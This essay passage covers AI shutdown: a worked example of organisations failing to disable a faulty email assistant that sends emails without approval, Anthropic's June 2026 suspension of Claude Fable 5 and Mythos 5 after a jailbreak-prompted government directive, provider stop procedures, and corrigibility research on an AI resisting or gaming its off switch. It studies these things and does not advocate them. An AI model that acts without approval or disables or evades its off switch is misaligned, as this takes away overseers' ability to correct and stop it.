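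AI can reach many people quickly this way. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The figure presumably counts everyone who could use the model, and Anthropic gave it while arguing against a government order. Organisations are harder to count. Surveys of employers probably miss some embedded AI, because an employer can't report a feature it doesn't know it has.

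### A fault in 10,000 organisations

Suppose an update makes an email assistant send replies without waiting for the user's approval. The feature is on in 10,000 organisations. The vendor publishes a warning but needs time to prepare a fix, so customers have to protect themselves. In this invented example, 90% of them hear of the fault, 60% of those have a usable switch, 80% of those act within two days, and 95% of those switches hold:

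10,000 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 4,104

After two days, the assistant is off in about 4,100 organisations and still running in about 5,900. The table shows the steps at which the shutdown fails, and how many organisations would have the assistant off if one step worked perfectly and the rest stayed the same.

| Step | Organisations remaining | Lost at this step | Total off if this step were perfect |
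|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the fault | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,560 |
| Have a usable switch | 5,400 | 3,600 | 6,840 |
| Act within two days | 4,320 | 1,080 | 5,130 |
| The switch holds | 4,104 | 216 | 4,320 |

The missing switches matter most. If every customer had a switch, 6,840 organisations would be protected, even if warnings remained patchy and administrators slow. Perfecting the other three steps together would protect only 6,000, because 40% of customers would still have no switch.

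The 60% is a guess, but it is roughly in line with the AI Agent Index, which found a documented way to stop 20 of its 30 agents, although it counted products rather than customers. Whether a customer has a switch can also depend on what it pays. For example, Google's Business editions lack the separate Gemini switches.

The 80% may be too high. Some settings take up to 48 hours to take effect, so an administrator who changes one on the second day may not see a result until the fourth. Even the Pentagon missed its deadline for removing Claude, despite a direct order.

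Turning the assistant off also protects an organisation only from its own copy. The 4,100 organisations that succeed can still receive unapproved emails from copies at the 5,900 that don't, and may act on them.

### When the switches share a fault

The 95% in the last step can mean two very different things. If the switches fail independently of one another, about 216 of the 4,320 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 14. A regulator could plan for that, because the number of failures will almost always be between 170 and 260.

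But the customers use the same vendor's code. In the extreme case, any failure comes from a bug that defeats every switch, so there is a 95% chance that all 4,320 work and a 5% chance that none do. The average number of failures is still 216, although there are never exactly 216.

Real products fall between these extremes, since a bug may affect only one version of an app or one region. The Copilot fault with confidential emails was close to the shared case, since one error in Microsoft's code made exclusions fail for customers in separate tenants. A faulty release could even break a feature and its switch together. Customers' switches are therefore not fully independent safeguards, because one fault can disable many of them.

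A single customer can discover a shared failure for everybody, whereas if switches failed independently, each organisation's test would reveal only its own problem. With shared code, one careful administrator testing a switch with an invented document might be enough, provided that the vendor listens and warns the others, which can't be taken for granted. Microsoft told Zack Korman that it wouldn't notify customers about the gap he had found in Copilot's audit log. A duty to publish known switch failures would take vendors little work compared with asking every customer to find the same bug.

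### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In an upstream shutdown, the model provider or vendor stops the AI for all customers at once, so organisations do not have to decide separately. The best-documented case so far was in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger restrictions on tasks such as finding security flaws. That Friday, a US government export control directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, which the firm describes as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

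Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence with the order.

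CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers anyway. A copy of Claude's status notice in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is timed at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that is UTC, Anthropic posted the notice about three and a half hours after receiving the order, and access may have ended before then.

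The stop also reached customers who had no account with Anthropic. Amazon's cloud service told its users that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for everyone in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant the same day. The suspension covered all ten places where Copilot offered the model, including several code editors, a phone app and a cloud agent. An administrator would have had to test each of these separately.

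Programs that called the model by name got errors. Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that connects its customers' software to AI models. On the morning of 13 June, it reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned. Anyone who relied only on the status page might have concluded that Fable 5 was working again.

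Anthropic's statement doesn't cover tasks that were already running. An agent calls the model for each step, so it would presumably have failed at its next call and left the task half done. This was a risk with Fable 5, which GitHub had said was designed for long autonomous work.

The suspension caused less disruption in products that offered several models. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and GitHub users could choose one. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the suspension affected only some access, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of a consultant's commentary.

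If a vendor automatically sends requests to another model, its customers benefit from uninterrupted service, but stopping the first model may not stop the feature built on it. Switching models solves the problem when the fault is in the first model. It would not have helped with the confidential emails, because the error was in Microsoft's code and a replacement model would have received the same messages.

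The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July, and customers of the big cloud platforms got it back soon afterwards.

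The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Fable 5's new safeguards flagged harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. A company that had built software on Fable 5 in June had good reason to retest that software in July.

### Why the stop was fast but not narrow

Anthropic could act quickly because it controlled the model, and the few companies that resold access did as it asked. Nobody had to find a setting or wait for an app to refresh its policies.

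The example of 10,000 organisations shows how much this speed is worth. If an upstream stop takes three and a half hours, the faulty assistant runs for about 1,460 organisation-days (10,000 × 3.5 ÷ 24). With local switches, suppose that the 4,104 successful organisations turn it off at a steady rate over the two days, so each runs it for one day on average. The other 5,896 run it throughout:

4,104 × 1 + 5,896 × 2 = 15,896 organisation-days

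That is about 11 times as much exposure. But the comparison assumes that someone upstream immediately decides to stop the feature. If the decision takes a day, the upstream total rises to about 11,460, and most of the advantage in the first two days disappears. To benefit from a fast switch, vendors also need to be able to decide quickly when to use it.

According to Roll Call, the stop was wider than the order because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's 12 June statement doesn't give this reason outright, but the order's terms make it plausible.

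Blocking access from other countries would have shut out Americans abroad and missed foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order also covered. An account also doesn't show the nationality of everyone who uses it. A business may use one account for hundreds of employees, and Anthropic may know nothing about a person whose request comes through another company's product.

The early return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations shows that narrower control was possible with a different test for access. A provider can check a customer against an approved list much more easily than it can check every user's passport. If the first order had used such a list, some customers might have kept their access, though somebody would have had to draw up the list beforehand.

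Central control also creates a central point of failure. On 16 July, users of GitHub Copilot had trouble with Fable 5 for about four and a half hours because of a fault at an upstream model provider, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). On average 1.4% of requests failed, but almost 31% failed at the worst point. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model, and customers need the same option when a provider stops a model on purpose.

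### What model providers document about stopping service

The June suspension was improvised, but model providers have written procedures for stopping service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as part of a study of 20 ways to govern AI while it is in use. One of the 20 is an off switch, which Ansari defines broadly to include slowing or suspending a customer's access, retiring a model with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe.

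Each company documents some of this. Under Anthropic's usage policy, its safeguards team escalates from throttling to suspension to termination. OpenAI announces model retirements by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to move. Amazon and Google follow their usual procedures for ending a cloud service, and Google also has consent and revocation procedures for certain advanced models.

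Throttling is the least disruptive of these measures and the easiest to adjust. Providers already limit how many requests each customer may send, and Anthropic's limits range from 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier to 4,000 in its highest. A provider that suspected a fault could lower a customer's limit while it investigated. This would reduce the number of wrong answers without cutting anyone off. However, an agent with a low limit could still do serious harm by sending a single email.

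Ansari rates the off switch as "currently deployable", the highest of four levels, which means that a major provider has the basic technology in commercial use. The rating doesn't show that a stop would be quick or complete, or that an outsider could verify it. A second person independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on 5, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

The documented procedures mostly cover customers who break the rules and models due to retire. Ansari's copies date from 22 May, three weeks before Anthropic had to withdraw two new models from customers who had done nothing wrong. The procedures also put the provider in charge. A hospital that wants its software vendor to stop using a model can't invoke Anthropic's escalation policy against the vendor.

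Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely repeats OpenAI's offering with Microsoft's business controls added. That makes sense for a study of model platforms, but those controls are often the ones that matter to an organisation trying to turn off an office assistant.

An upstream switch also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Ansari considered how each of the 20 mechanisms would perform against opponents with different roles and resources. Against a state that runs the AI itself and doesn't want to stop, 17 were inadequate, including the off switch, and the other three helped only partly. The switch is also much less effective against a skilled developer who retrains a model to evade its controls, unless the provider can block access from outside the model. And if people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can cut them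 off. The Swiss Parliament's assistant, PIA, uses open-weight models run by Swisscom, which could stop it, but the models' developers couldn't do so remotely.

### Where the switch should be

The case for local switches is that many faults are local, and so is the knowledge needed to deal with them. Suppose a call-handling AI misunderstands the street names in one county. The supervisor there will probably notice first, and knows whether enough people are on shift to take the calls. A national shutdown would also send calls back to centres where the AI was working well and nobody was free to answer. If a fault affects 500 of 10,000 customers, turning the feature off upstream takes it away from the other 9,500 without benefiting them.

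In the example, however, 5,900 organisations didn't manage to turn the assistant off. Supporters of local control can reply that most of them had no usable switch, and that vendors could provide one. That would help a great deal, but 3,160 organisations would still be running the feature after two days. This may be acceptable if the assistant writes poor summaries, but not if it emails patients' records to strangers, because the patients had no part in the decision to keep it on.

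For faults that severe, someone has to be able to stop the AI everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025) make the most far-reaching version of this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to escape human control by default. The paper calls on countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use on demand. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger of extinction should want this capacity, for example to limit terrorists' use of AI.

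They are concerned with the most powerful AI, not email assistants, and a switch for one doesn't require a switch for the other. But their point about preparation applies to both. Anthropic could stop two models in an evening because it already had the means.

The main objection to upstream control is that a mistaken decision affects everyone. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases if the government applied it to the whole industry. Customers had even less say than Anthropic. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits, and they rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium.

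Better rules could reduce this problem. Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Fortune (2026), the company later agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. With such a scale, a minor jailbreak might lead to closer monitoring and a severe one to a shutdown. Reviewing every stop beforehand would remove the speed that makes upstream control valuable, so it seems better to allow urgent stops and review them within days. The AI Kill Switch Act takes roughly this approach.

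A different answer is to reduce the number of switches that people have to use in an emergency. If features are opt-in, an organisation that never wanted one has nothing to turn off. Suppose that only 3,000 of the 10,000 organisations choose to enable the email assistant. All of them have a usable switch, because they used it to turn the feature on. With the other percentages unchanged, the number still running it after two days is:

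3,000 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 948

That compares with 5,896 when the feature is on by default. The difference comes partly from having fewer users and partly from ensuring each has a switch.

Fable 5 was opt-in for many organisations. GitHub left it off for business and enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. Microsoft did the same in Copilot Cowork, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio. Microsoft described the model as a preview for evaluation rather than everyday work, and let administrators limit it to certain users. Losing the model on 12 June therefore didn't affect organisations that had left it off, and it interrupted only evaluation work at those that had followed Microsoft's advice.

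Opt-in still means fewer people get useful features, which is a reason to reserve it for riskier features. Fable 5 was a good candidate because it sent data to a company that would keep the data for up to 30 days under its own terms. An organisation that opts in can also come to depend on the feature and be no better prepared than anyone else when it stops. But opting in is a natural time to name a fallback, since someone is already making a decision about the feature.

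These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they suit faults in different places. The model provider is best placed to stop a dangerous model, and the customer is best placed to turn off a score that it misuses in its own rules. The vendor can turn off one faulty feature for all its customers and leave the rest of the software running. It should have done this for the email assistant when it published the warning, instead of asking 10,000 administrators to act.

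### What off-switch research assumes

AI safety researchers have studied shutdown mainly as a question about the AI's incentives. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They looked for a design that would give an AI no reason to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or to trick them into pressing it, but didn't find a fully satisfactory one.

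In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem mathematically as the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is meant to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would. If the person knows whether the action is good for them and chooses accordingly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the person will stop only harmful actions. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason is weaker if the person tends to make mistakes.

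Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of costing 20. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Wait for the person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is clearly best, but its value of 6 depends on a person who sees the problem and can press a switch that works. With embedded software, it is often an employee who notices the fault, an administrator who controls the setting, and the vendor who decides what the setting does. Any of these abilities may be missing, even if the AI would stop as soon as it received a valid instruction.

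To extend the game to allow for this, let *q* be the probability that a harmful action stops when it should. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8 × (1 − *q*). In the example of 10,000 organisations, the chance that a given one had stopped the assistant within two days was about 41%. With that value of *q*, waiting is worth only about 1.3. If *q* is below 25%, the value of waiting is negative, and the person would do better to switch the AI off from the start.

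The robot behaves perfectly in this calculation. All the lost value comes from missing warnings, missing switches, slow responses and faulty code, and improving the AI's motives would fix none of these. An organisation that can't show that it can stop a risky feature therefore has a good reason not to turn it on, however cooperative the AI is.
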